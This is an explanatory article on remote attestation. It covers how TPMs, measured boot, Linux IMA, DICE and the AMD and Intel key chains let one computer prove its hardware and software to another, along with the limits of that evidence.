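# Remote attestation: verifying the hardware and software of computers that cannot be inspected

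## What remote attestation is and who takes part in it

Remote attestation is a procedure in which one computer gives another signed evidence of its own hardware and the software it started. It helps people decide whether to rely on a machine they cannot inspect. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025), a specification from the industry body behind a widely used security chip, defines attestation as a process for determining that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised modifications. Companies use it to keep compromised laptops off their networks, and websites can use it to check the device a customer logs in with. In cloud computing, it is often used to withhold a decryption key from a machine until the machine's evidence has passed.

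### One exchange, from challenge to decision

A hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server in a cloud company's data centre. Nobody from the hospital will ever see the server, and the company's administrators control the machine it runs on. An encrypted connection protects the records only until they arrive. The server might then run the analysis program the hospital chose, or an altered copy that also sends the records elsewhere. Kimmich starts from a similar problem in an introduction for the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

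So the hospital sends a challenge before releasing any records. The challenge contains a nonce, an unpredictable number that the hospital uses only once. Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could record a good answer, change the software and then replay the recording.

The server already holds measurements of its software. A measurement is a hash of a piece of code or configuration. The machine usually computes it before the code runs. A hash function turns input of any length into a short value of fixed length. NIST, the US standards institute, expects an approved hash function to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same value, or to find an input that produces a value chosen in advance. If someone changes one byte of the analysis program, its measurement changes, and an attacker cannot feasibly build a malicious program with the same measurement as the approved one.

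Protected hardware in the server then combines the measurements and the nonce into one message and signs it, producing a signed message called a quote. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The check fails if even one bit of the message has changed. The private key used here, called the attestation key, stays inside the protected hardware.

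The quote comes back with certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates form a chain when the key in one is used to check the signature on the next. The chain starts from a key that the checking party already holds and has decided to accept, in this case the chip manufacturer's. The hospital passes the quote and certificates to a verifier, which checks the chain and the quote's signature and nonce, compares the measurements with those it expects from approved software, and returns a signed verdict. The hospital's system then applies its own rule to the verdict and either releases the key to the records or keeps it.

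### The hardware underneath

"Protected hardware" can mean two different things. One is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component, often a separate chip, that stores measurements and signs quotes. Other code on the machine computes each hash and sends it to the TPM, which cannot check whether the hash is correct and will sign a false value if it receives one.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor isolated from the operating system and from the machine's administrator. *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Architecture* (Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues) defines it as an environment in which only authorised code can run, and where code outside can neither read nor tamper with the data in use. It adds that several technologies can implement a TEE and that the level of security depends on which one is used. A TPM quote could show the hospital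 what software the server started, but the hospital would want a TEE because a TPM alone does not block the cloud company's staff from accessing the records.

Each layer of a machine provides evidence about the layer above it. Firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system. The component at the bottom is the root of trust, which NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* describes as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Niemi, Sovio and Ekberg point out in *Towards Interoperable Enclave Attestation* that no other trusted component on the device can attest the root. A verifier can check that the root is genuine by its signature, but has to trust the manufacturer about everything else about it.

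The trusted computing base includes the root and all the other hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the evidence to be true. A flaw anywhere in it can produce false evidence with a valid signature. Niemi and colleagues cite numerous attacks on the TEEs of Intel and AMD, including some that compromised attestation itself.

### From the TPM to a common vocabulary

Remote attestation reached ordinary computers through the PC industry. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance began work in 1999 and released its first specifications, including one for the TPM, in 2001. Tech Monitor reported at the time that only IBM had brought products to market when the Trusted Computing Group took over in 2003. According to the Trusted Computing Group, estimates of the number of TPMs in various systems approached one billion in 2010, and the redesigned TPM 2.0 of 2014 became an international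 standard a year later. Processor makers also built TEEs into the main chip. Niemi and colleagues date Arm's TrustZone to 2005, Intel's SGX to 2015 and AMD's SEV, which isolates whole virtual machines, to 2017. In March 2019 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols, formed a working group on remote attestation because, according to its *WG Action* (2019), there was no interoperable way to create and process evidence across manufacturers. The group's architecture appeared in January 2023 as RFC 9334. In November 2026, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page still listed the formats for reference values and attestation results, which would help put the architecture into practice, as drafts.

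### The roles in RFC 9334

Most of the field's current vocabulary comes from that document, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. It is informational, outside the IETF's standards track, and it defines no protocol. Two products can both follow its terms and still be unable to exchange a single message. Five roles carry the work:

| Role | In the hospital's case | What it contributes |
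|---|---|---|
| Attester | The rented server, or the TEE inside it | Evidence: signed statements about its hardware, firmware, software and settings |
| Verifier | A checking service | The attestation result, a signed judgement on the evidence |
| Relying party | The hospital system that holds the key to the records | The decision to release the key or keep it |
| Endorser | The chip's manufacturer | Endorsements: signed statements that vouch for the device or its keys |
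| Reference value provider | The publisher of the analysis program, and the makers of the firmware | Reference values: the measurements to expect |

The verifier and the relying party each have an owner, usually an administrator, who writes its policy. The verifier's policy sets conditions on the evidence, such as requiring a measurement to equal a reference value or a version number to fall within a range. The relying party's policy determines what to do with the verifier's result. For example, a hospital might let a server with slightly old firmware process appointment times but not diagnoses.

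One organisation can hold several roles. A manufacturer often supplies both endorsements and reference values, and the hospital could run its own verifier. Who runs the verifier matters because the relying party acts on the verifier's signed result and may never examine the evidence. If the cloud company runs it, the hospital must again take the cloud company's word. To address such doubts, Birkholz and colleagues let the relying party require the verifier to attest itself first, though somebody then has to appraise that evidence too.

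Remote attestation assigns separate roles so that producing evidence is kept apart from judging it. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), a study of an open-source verifier, states that an attester cannot make a measurement true by signing it. The signature shows who made the statement. To decide whether to believe it, the verifier relies on the endorser's statements about how the device collects measurements and compares those measurements with reference values.

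### Passport and background check

The messages between these parties can take two main routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets an attestation result and shows that result to the relying party, much as a traveller gets a passport from one office and presents it at a border. In the background-check model, used in the hospital example above, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result, as an employer might contact an applicant's former employer.

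The passport model suits a machine that has to satisfy many relying parties, because the machine can keep one result and present it repeatedly. However, the result describes the machine as it was when the verifier examined it, so each relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept. A background check can produce new evidence for each decision, but the verifier must be reachable at that moment, and the check may expose details of the attester's configuration to every relying party that requests one.

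The choice of model also affects which formats need to be standardised. In the passport model, a relying party must be able to read the verifier's results for any machine, so Birkholz and colleagues consider a common format more important for results than for evidence. In a background check, the relying party forwards the evidence without reading it, so the evidence can take any form that the verifier understands. Intel's *Attestation patterns* describes how Intel Trust Authority, the company's verification service, supports both models. The same machine may also use both, one to join a network and the other to obtain confidential data from a server on it.

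### Which device, what software, when and where

Birkholz and colleagues write that "trust is a choice one makes about another system", whereas trustworthiness is a quality of the system that can inform that choice. Attestation provides information about trustworthiness. The hospital may still reject a server that passes every check, perhaps because its contract covers a different server.

How much information it supplies depends on what the hospital wants to know, and people often run four questions together here.

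The signature and the certificate chain help identify the device, but they may do so less specifically than the relying party needs. A manufacturer's endorsement can show that a chip is a genuine product of that manufacturer, but many machines contain such a chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. For that, the company needs a record of the individual devices or their keys.

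**What software did the machine start?** The measurements address this only for the parts of the software that the machine measured. They may leave out code added later or changes made in memory while a program was running.

**When was this true?** Attestation can establish this only in part. A matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the quote after the hospital sent the challenge. The measurements in the quote may be much older, since a machine can store values from start-up and sign them weeks later. The machine's state can also change just after it signs. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that a verifier sometimes cannot know whether evidence still matches the machine's state. In such cases the verifier uses evidence made as recently as possible as an approximation.

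Attestation usually doesn't show where a computer is. In the hospital's exchange, the same server running the same software would also pass from a warehouse in another country. The founding charter of the IETF's working group lists what a relying party may want evidence about, including a component's identity, manufacturing origin, integrity and configuration. Current location is not on the list, though the list ends with a catch-all for other factors. An attester could add a satellite-navigation reading to its evidence, but the signature would show only that the machine reported that reading. If someone fed the receiver a false signal, the machine would sign the false reading too.

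Not knowing where a device is weakens the other answers, because physical possession makes a number of attacks possible. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier's owner may therefore accept a device on their own premises but reject the same model in someone else's possession, as the hospital's server is by design.

### A measurement identifies code and does not show that it is safe

If the approved analysis program has a flaw that leaks records, a server running it will return the expected measurement and still leak the records. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their first lines, where they refer to systems in a good state "(for some value of 'good')".

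Niemi and colleagues argue that a relying party can safely trust a program when it can identify the program unambiguously, the program runs shielded from outside influence, and there is some reason to expect it to behave well. They consider all three conditions necessary. Attestation can provide the identification and a TEE can provide the shielding, but the reason to expect good behaviour has to come from elsewhere. The relying party can analyse the code itself, though few hospitals could do this. It can also accept a third party's approval of the code, or rely on a trusted compiler or interpreter that turns the program into a more trustworthy form before it runs.

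With proprietary software, the third party is often the developer. The hospital cannot read the code, so a matching hash shows only that the server runs the program the developer specified. *Attestable Audit* (2026) assumes a malicious developer who may supply forged or outdated reference values. It proposes tying the running program to the results of an audit of its source code, without disclosing the code to the verifier. The relying party then no longer needs to trust the developer's reference values, but it still has to decide how much to trust the audit.

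## How a machine's software is measured

When the hospital's rented server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one, sends the hash to the TPM and only then runs it. Engineers call this measured boot.

### From the first instruction to the kernel

After a reset, the processor begins with a small piece of code at a fixed place in the firmware. Nothing on the machine has checked this code. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile*, the main specification for measured boot on PCs, requires it to be immutable, but only in the sense that nobody except the manufacturer has a way to change it. (The Trusted Computing Group still listed the December 2023 version as the latest in November 2026.)

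The first code to run hashes the rest of the firmware and hands over control to it. The firmware prepares the memory and devices, then hashes the bootloader, the program that finds and loads the operating system. The bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) calls the processor running the first code the "root of trust for measurement". The TPM contains two more roots, one that stores the measurements and one that reports them.

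Each component has to hash the next one before running it. If the firmware ran the bootloader first and hashed it afterwards, an altered bootloader could replace itself in memory with the original before the firmware hashed it.

An altered component can still report a false hash for whatever comes after it. For example, a malicious bootloader could start an altered kernel and send the TPM the hash of the genuine one. But the firmware has already sent the TPM the malicious bootloader's own hash. The first altered component always has an unaltered one before it, so at least one unexpected hash reaches the TPM. The malicious bootloader must then be prevented from removing that hash.

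### The extend rule

The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, software cannot set a register directly. It can only send an "extend" command with a register number and a hash, and the TPM then computes

```
new = H(old || measurement)
```

where H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. With SHA-256, a common choice, the register holds 32 bytes however many measurements go into it. If F, L and K are the hashes of the firmware, bootloader and kernel, and all three go into one register that starts at zero, the TPM computes:

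```
R1 = H(0  || F)
R2 = H(R1 || L)
R3 = H(R2 || K)
```

The register's final value depends on the order of the measurements. For example, suppose we replace the real hash function H with a rule that multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. With F = 20, L = 35 and K = 7, the register goes from 0 to 20, then 95, then 92. If the kernel's measurement arrives before the bootloader's, the register goes from 0 to 20, then 67, then 36.

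Suppose an attacker alters the bootloader, which changes its measurement from 35 to 50. The firmware sends 50 before the altered bootloader runs, so the register holds 10 instead of 95. Sending the genuine kernel's 7 would then give 37, but the verifier expects 92. The attacker now controls the machine and can send the TPM any number. Under the toy rule, sending 62 hides the alteration, because 3 × 10 + 62 = 92. With SHA-256, the attacker would need to find a value that, joined to the wrong register value, hashes to exactly R3, and the best known general method is to try about 2^256 candidates.

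For a register value to identify a sequence of measurements, it is enough that nobody can feasibly find two sequences that produce the same value. Osborn and Challener describe the hash function as one-to-one, so that each value represents a unique sequence, but no function that shortens its input can strictly be one-to-one. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) recommends longer hashes such as SHA-384 or SHA-512 for measured boot, because quantum computers could speed up the search for two sequences with the same value.

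Restarting the machine returns the boot registers to their starting values, but it also sends the processor back to the first code, which measures everything again. The Trusted Computing Group forbids PC makers to let the TPM reset without the rest of the machine, because malicious software could then clear the registers and enter a good set of hashes. If the first code fails to start the TPM, later code might start it and fill the empty registers with false measurements. To prevent this, the first code must make the TPM inaccessible, or restart or disable the machine.

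### Which measurement goes into which register

A real PC spreads its measurements over several registers. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a guide by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay that the IETF published in December 2024, describes the usual convention. Even-numbered registers mostly hold measurements of code, and the odd-numbered register after each one holds measurements of that code's configuration.

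| Registers | Code | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Main firmware and built-in drivers | Firmware settings and boot order |
| 2 and 3 | Drivers for add-in devices | Settings and data for those drivers |
| 4 and 5 | Bootloader, and each attempt to boot | Bootloader settings and the disk's partition table |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | – | Secure boot keys and policy |
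| 8 and 9 | Code that the bootloader measures | Configuration that the bootloader measures |
| 10 | Files that the operating system measures | Files that the operating system measures |

The split lets an administrator add a network card, which changes register 2, without changing register 0. According to coreboot's *Measured Boot*, that open-source firmware project similarly puts data that changes at every start in a separate register, so that people can still calculate the other registers' values in advance.

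Just before the firmware first tries to start an operating system, it extends a fixed value called a separator into registers 0 to 7. The separator divides the firmware's measurements from anything that later software adds to those registers. If the firmware fails to take one of its own measurements, it extends a different fixed value, so the registers won't match their expected values for the rest of that session.

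### The event log and how a verifier replays it

Nobody can work out from a register value which hashes went into it, so the machine also keeps an event log. Each entry records one measurement's register number, event type and hash, along with some descriptive data. The log is stored in ordinary memory, where malicious software can edit it.

The verifier first checks the signature and nonce on the quote. For each register, it then starts from the initial value and applies the extend rule to the logged hashes in order. If the result equals the quoted register, the hashes in the log are the ones the TPM received, in that order. The verifier can then look up each hash among its reference values. Software on the machine can corrupt the log, but it can't produce a false log that matches the quoted register. If an attacker had deleted the malicious bootloader's entry, for example, the replay would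 end at a different value.

Fedorkow and colleagues call the registers "only vehicles" for certifying the log entries. A verifier could skip the log and compare each register with a known good final value. This works well enough for a register that rarely changes, but each combination of approved software produces a different final value. If a company approves four firmware versions, five bootloaders and six kernels, and one of each is measured into the same register, a verifier needs 120 acceptable final values, or only 15 acceptable hashes if it reads the log. Differences in measurement order add more final values, since the Trusted Computing Group treats most of the order as advisory and expects models from the same manufacturer to differ.

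strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, part of the documentation for an open-source VPN program, shows the log of an Intel machine running Ubuntu. The log has 136 entries that went into registers and three that did not. The first measured entry records that Boot Guard, an Intel processor feature, had measured the firmware's first code.

The three other entries are informational. The firmware never extends such entries into a register, so the replay doesn't protect them. Some of the descriptive data in other entries is also unprotected. When the firmware loads a program, it extends the program's hash, but the log entry also contains the path the program came from. An attacker can rewrite that path, so a verifier can't safely rely on it.

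An uncompromised machine can also fail the replay, because the operating system may collect the log before the firmware has finished adding to it. The firmware profile therefore requires a second table for late events, and the verifier needs both the log and this table.

### Measured boot records and secure boot blocks

Secure boot also checks each component before it runs, but the check is local. The machine verifies the manufacturer's signature on the next component and halts if the signature is wrong. Measured boot records the component's hash and continues, whatever the hash is. D'Onghia and Lioy describe secure boot as a chain of trust and measured boot as a chain of measurements.

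Recording measurements is useful only if something later depends on them. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026), a practitioner's account of attesting a company's servers, gives two examples. The company's certificate service can refuse a certificate to a server with the wrong measurements, which keeps that server from communicating with the others. The TPM can also "seal" a disk key, releasing it only when chosen registers hold chosen values, so a server that started the wrong software cannot read its own disk.

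Measured boot doesn't stop any software from running, but it lets a verifier detect problems that secure boot misses. In Wisehart's example, secure boot would accept a malicious driver with a valid signature, but a verifier would see that the driver's hash isn't among its reference values. Measured boot also helps a remote party, who cannot otherwise see whether secure boot was on, because register 7 records the secure boot policy and the keys in use.

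A verifier can judge code by its hash or by who signed it. The Trusted Computing Group notes that signers' identities are easier to manage, but they don't distinguish a version with a security hole from a trusted company's other releases. It therefore suggests recording both, so that the verifier can use the hash to identify the version and the signer's identity to find out whom to ask about whether it has been revoked.

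An owner may be able to turn measurement off altogether, but the firmware must then disable the TPM. This prevents an unmeasured machine from keeping a set of registers that appears normal.

### Measuring files as Linux loads them

Measured boot usually stops around the kernel, before the hospital's analysis program starts. On Linux, the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the process. Before a program or other file covered by its policy is used, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to its own log and extends the hash into register 10. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the log's first entry is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which ties the log to the boot measurements.

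IMA also has a feature called appraisal, which compares a file with a stored hash or signature and denies access if they do not match. Appraisal needs neither a TPM nor a verifier.

IMA's policy determines what it measures. The built-in policy for the trusted computing base covers every program that runs, shared libraries, kernel modules, firmware that the kernel loads, and any file that root, the administrator account, opens for reading. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* advises against the simple option of measuring everything, which can produce a large log. An entry can take 300 bytes, and a system might have 5,000 entries after start-up and 100,000 later on, so its log would grow from 1.5 megabytes to 30. If the policy includes files that change constantly, such as databases, the log can reach millions of entries. Measuring so much also slows the machine down, because the TPM is slow.

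A verifier can keep up with a long log by tracking which entries it has processed and requesting only those added since the last quote. Variation is harder to handle. Programs start in different orders on different days, so register 10 has no single correct final value and the verifier always needs the log. No publisher can supply a reference value for a file that changes every minute.

Some log entries record that a file's measurement may not be reliable. If one program has a file open for writing while another opens it to read, the contents may change while IMA is hashing them or just afterwards. IMA treats this as a violation and can log a hash of all zeros. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, it is up to the user to decide how far to trust the entries that follow.

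Linux can also restart into a new kernel without resetting the hardware. Register 10 then keeps its old value, and the verifier needs the logs from before and after the restart. Linux can carry the old log across, but if it makes any measurements between loading the new kernel and switching to it, it loses them, and a machine nobody has tampered with fails its check.

### Keeping the reference values up to date

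Every software update produces new hashes. The verifier needs the new reference values before the first updated machine reports in, or it will reject a correctly updated machine. It also has to accept the old values until the last machine has updated. Wisehart calls measuring every step of the boot process on every machine in an organisation "a tremendous undertaking", because it affects how the organisation builds and distributes its firmware and kernels.

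Sealed keys make this worse because a firmware update can leave a machine unable to unlock its disk. The usual remedy is to seal the key to a policy instead of fixed register values. Whoever holds the policy's signing key can then approve new values, centrally or on the machine, and the TPM will accept them. The verifier or disk key then depends on that signing key as well as on the measurements.

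Signatures can reduce the work of checking files, because a verifier without a list of approved hashes can instead check the publisher's signature on each file in the IMA log. According to the IMA documentation, this proves the file's origin but not that the verifier's owner approves of it. For example, an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

### When one part of a machine measures another

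Birkholz and colleagues describe this process without assuming a TPM. Inside an attester, an attesting environment collects information about a target environment. On a machine with a TPM, the attesting environment is the TPM together with the code that feeds it. In their layered example, permanent code measures the bootloader as a target environment. The bootloader then becomes the attesting environment for the kernel, which could in turn measure an application. The resulting evidence has one set of claims per measured layer. Claims about the bottom layer usually come from an endorser.

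The bootloader must not be able to change the claims about itself. To ensure this, Birkholz and colleagues allow the layer below either to sign the claims or to store them where the bootloader cannot tamper with them. The TPM's registers provide such storage. Small devices without a TPM often use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), in which each layer's key depends on that layer's measurement. For a confidential VM, the processor's security hardware and firmware take the first measurement when the VM launches.

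Some machines have parts that run side by side as well as layers stacked on one another. Birkholz and colleagues use a large router as their example of such a composite device. Each card runs its own software and produces its own evidence, but only the main card can reach the verifier. This card, called the lead attester, collects the other cards' evidence and adds evidence about which cards are present. It may also appraise the other cards and pass on only the results, which saves the outside verifier work but requires it to trust the main card's appraisal.

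An ordinary server has some of the same structure. Its management controller, which lets administrators operate it remotely, has its own processor and firmware. The Trusted Computing Group requires the main firmware to try to detect such a controller and record its presence, but only recommends measuring the controller's firmware. It also only recommends collecting measurements from other built-in components that can report their own, though its specification says this may become mandatory. A server can therefore pass attestation with every hash correct for its main processor while other processors inside it run unmeasured code.

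### What the hashes leave out

Ordinary data mostly goes unmeasured. This matters when data controls what a program does. If the hospital's analysis program takes its instructions from a database, someone can redirect it by editing a row, and all the measurements will still match.

Measurements cover only part of a machine's configuration. PC makers may let owners choose which optional firmware settings to measure. The firmware records which of these measurements are turned on, so a verifier can at least see that a setting was not measured. The specification also excludes secrets and values that keep changing, such as the clock.

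Scripts can go unmeasured because the program that runs them is a separate file. If an ordinary user starts Python and gives it a script, IMA's built-in policy measures Python, which is on every list of approved programs. It doesn't measure the script, because Python only reads that file, and the policy measures files being read only when root reads them. The policy also skips several special filesystems, including tmpfs, which keeps ordinary files in memory, so a program started from tmpfs leaves no entry in the log. An administrator can write a stricter policy, but the log will then be longer and list more files that have no reference values.

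IMA does not detect changes in memory after the hash is taken, and Fedorkow and colleagues leave such changes out of their guide.

The most serious gap is probably a flaw in approved code. The argument that an altered component will be detected assumes that an unaltered one measures it correctly. Suppose the approved bootloader has a flaw that lets an attacker take control of it with a malformed settings file. The firmware has already measured the bootloader and recorded the expected hash, because the bootloader's code has not changed. The attacker can now start any kernel and send the TPM the hash of the approved one. If the settings file was not measured, every register will match its expected value. The verifier's main defence is to stop accepting that version of the bootloader, which it can do only after someone has found the flaw.

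## The keys that sign evidence and why anyone believes them

Anyone can write a program that makes up the expected register values and signs them with its own key. The hospital's verifier therefore needs a reason to believe that the key that signed a quote is held in genuine hardware. In every widely used scheme, that reason ultimately depends on a statement by the company that made the chip.

### Two keys in one TPM

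Each TPM holds a large random number called the endorsement primary seed, which never leaves the chip. From this seed the TPM derives its endorsement key, a public-private key pair that identifies the chip. The same inputs always produce the same key, so the TPM can discard the endorsement key and recreate it when needed. The manufacturer normally signs a certificate for the public key. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024), the certificate also describes the chip's origin and security qualities.

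On most PCs the endorsement key can only decrypt, so it can't sign quotes, although that would be the simplest design. The Trusted Computing Group recommends this restriction for devices that belong to a particular person, because a signature from a permanent key would identify the device. The group allows servers, routers and printers to sign with the endorsement key, since their owners usually want to identify each one.

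The TPM normally signs quotes with a second key, the attestation key, which it generates itself. This key is "restricted", so the TPM will use it only to sign hashes that the TPM has computed. Every quote begins with a fixed marker value, and the TPM will not sign outside data that begins with the same marker. Malicious software therefore cannot write a false quote and have the TPM sign it. It could do so with an unrestricted signing key, so a verifier has to check whether the key is restricted.

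### Credential activation, step by step

The manufacturer's certificate covers only the endorsement key, and the TPM may have generated the attestation key a minute ago. If the endorsement key can only decrypt, it cannot sign a statement about the new key. Credential activation solves this problem with a test that only a chip holding both keys can pass. Google's *Credential Activation*, a guide that comes with the company's attestation software, calls it "a poorly documented TPM concept".

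Suppose the hospital runs a certificate authority, a service that issues certificates, and wants to certify the rented server's attestation key.

1. The server sends the endorsement key's certificate, the public half of the attestation key and a list of the attestation key's properties.
2. The authority follows the certificate to the TPM's manufacturer. It also checks that the listed properties describe a restricted signing key that cannot leave its TPM. It then hashes the public key and the properties together to get the attestation key's "name".
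3. The authority picks a random secret and a random seed. It encrypts the secret as shown below, and encrypts the seed so that only the endorsement key can recover it.
4. The server passes the result to its TPM and indicates which two keys to use.
5. The TPM recovers the seed with the endorsement key. It works out the name of the attestation key it actually holds and recomputes the checksum. If the checksum matches, the TPM decrypts the secret and outputs it.
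6. The server returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

In step 3, the authority computes:

```
encryption key = KDF(seed, "STORAGE", name)
ciphertext     = Encrypt(encryption key, secret)
checksum key   = KDF(seed, "INTEGRITY")
checksum       = HMAC(checksum key, ciphertext || name)
```

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into others. HMAC is a hash that only someone with the right key can compute.

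Malicious software on the server could generate its own key, keep a copy and claim that the key cannot leave the TPM. The real TPM can recover the seed, but it will not load an outside key marked as unable to leave. If the attacker changes that marking so that the TPM accepts the key, the key's name changes and the checksum no longer matches.

The authority now knows that both keys are in one TPM, but it can't prove this to anyone else, because it could have made up the whole exchange without a TPM. Other parties have to rely on the certificate it issues. The test also doesn't identify the machine that contains the TPM. To identify it, a manufacturer can issue a platform certificate, which lists the TPM and other components it built into a particular machine.

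### Hiding a permanent identity

The endorsement certificate normally stays the same for the life of the chip. If a laptop showed it to every website, the websites could compare their records and recognise the laptop.

One answer is a privacy certificate authority. The laptop goes through credential activation with the authority, which then issues a certificate confirming that the laptop's attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM, without identifying the TPM. The laptop can generate a new attestation key for each website, so the websites can't match their records. But the authority sees the endorsement key every time, so if it keeps records and shares them, the websites can link the laptop's visits.

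Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004, removes the need to trust the authority with this information. The TPM generates a secret number *f*. An issuer checks the endorsement key once and signs *f* without seeing it. When the TPM later signs something, it includes a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a validly signed secret. The proof reveals neither the secret nor the issuer's signature. Even if the issuer and the verifier pool their records, they cannot tell which TPM signed.

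This anonymity would also protect someone who had stolen a TPM's secret. DAA therefore lets a verifier require a tag in each signature. The TPM hashes the verifier's name to a number *B* and computes

```
tag = B^f
```

in a mathematical setting where nobody can feasibly work back from the tag to *f*. The same TPM always produces the same tag for one website, and its tags for two websites cannot be linked. A bank could thus notice that a single "laptop" logs in thousands of times a day. If a stolen *f* becomes public, every verifier can compute its tag and reject it. A careful thief would keep *f* private, and then the verifier can only look for suspicious use.

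Intel built its first attestation service for SGX on a variant of DAA and later moved to ordinary certificates.

### DICE: changed code gets different keys

DICE, the scheme for small devices without a TPM, needs only a secret and a small amount of trusted code or circuitry. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes these requirements.

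The device holds a random number called the unique device secret (UDS). After a reset, the DICE engine reads the secret, hashes the first piece of code that will run and combines the two into a compound device identifier (CDI):

```
CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first code))
```

A manufacturer may also use a plain hash, H(UDS || H(first code)), though HMAC protects the device secret better. The engine then blocks access to the device secret until the next reset, erases any traces of it from memory, and passes the CDI to the first code.

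Each later stage can repeat the process, with its own CDI in place of the device secret:

```
CDI1 = HMAC(UDS, H(layer 1))
CDI2 = KDF(CDI1, H(layer 2))
CDI3 = KDF(CDI2, H(layer 3))
```

On Android, each stage derives a key pair from its Compound Device Identifier (CDI) and signs a certificate for the next stage's public key, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*. The certificate also includes the next stage's hash. The chain starts with a permanent key pair that is derived only from the device secret and identifies the device.

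If an attacker replaces layer 2, layer 1 hashes the altered code, which produces a different CDI2 and so a different key pair. Layer 1 then certifies that key pair together with the altered hash. The attacker can't sign with the genuine layer's key, because the altered code never receives the genuine CDI2. The attacker also can't forge a certificate listing the genuine hash, because that would require CDI1. A TPM, by contrast, signs good and bad register values with the same attestation key.

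A security patch also changes the keys, which can help after a secret is stolen. An attacker who steals CDI2 through a flaw in layer 2 cannot compute the patched layer's CDI2 without CDI1, but can still sign as the old version until verifiers reject it. A flaw in layer 1 that leaks CDI1 is worse, because an attacker with CDI1 can compute CDI2 for any version of layer 2, including patched ones.

Nothing measures the DICE engine. Some manufacturers can update the engine, and the update normally leaves the CDI unchanged, so a verifier has to trust the manufacturer's update process.

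### AMD's chain

On AMD's current confidential VMs, which use a technology called SEV-SNP, a small security processor inside the main chip signs the evidence, usually with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). According to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), the firmware derives this key from secrets unique to the chip and from the version of the trusted computing base. AMD's signing key certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key.

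enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*, documentation from a confidential computing company, adds that a VCEK can be computed for any firmware version up to the current one. A chain of hashes has this property. If the secret for version 9 is the hash of the secret for version 10, and so on downwards, firmware at version 8 can compute the secret for version 7 but cannot reverse the hash to reach version 9. A chip that still runs a flawed version 8 therefore cannot pass as a patched one.

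Verifiers get these certificates from AMD's key distribution service. A request contains the chip's identifier and its firmware versions but no public key. This implies that AMD can compute the key itself, so the chip's key material has probably also existed outside the chip.

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an alternative that AMD offers cloud providers. The provider obtains key material from AMD and loads it into its chips, and a separate AMD key signs the certificates. The hospital then learns which provider's key signed the evidence, but not which chip it came from.

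### Intel's chain

Intel adds a step because software does the signing. An enclave is a TEE that protects a single program, and Intel supplies a "quoting enclave" that signs evidence. The quoting enclave generates an attestation key on the machine and puts a hash of the key into a report about itself. A second enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, signs that report with the provisioning certification key. According to Intel, this key is specific to the processor or platform and to the security versions of its hardware and the second enclave, and only enclaves signed by Intel can use it. Intel issues a certificate for the key.

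The verifier follows the same links in reverse. It checks the quote with the attestation key, the attestation key with the quoting enclave's report, the report with the provisioning certification key, and that key with Intel's certificates. Intel's confidential VMs also rely on a quoting enclave.

The machine can replace its attestation key without asking Intel for a new certificate. But both enclaves become part of the trusted computing base, and a flaw in the quoting enclave could expose a key that verifiers accept. Intel publishes the quoting enclave's expected identity so verifiers can check it as well.

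| Scheme | Key that signs the evidence | Origin of that key | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Attestation key | The TPM generates it | A certificate authority, which relies on the manufacturer's endorsement certificate |
| DICE | The last layer's key | The device derives it from its secret and the code's hashes | Each layer for the next, and usually the manufacturer for the first key |
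| AMD SEV-SNP | VCEK | The chip derives it from its secrets and firmware version | AMD |
| Intel SGX and TDX | The quoting enclave's attestation key | The quoting enclave generates it | Intel, through the provisioning certification key |

Someone who stole a manufacturer's root key, or a government that compelled the manufacturer to sign, could certify a key held in ordinary software, and every check above would pass.

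### Keys made on the device and keys injected at the factory

A TPM's manufacturer may let the chip generate its own seed or inject one at the factory. The TPM records which happened, and software can read that record.

When a seed is injected at the factory, a copy has existed outside the chip. Anyone who obtained the factory's copies could impersonate those chips without touching them. Generating the seed on the chip avoids this risk but depends on the chip's source of randomness. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which an instruction for generating random numbers could return values that were not random enough and still signal success. They add that this flaw doesn't show a weakness in the separate generator inside AMD's security processor.

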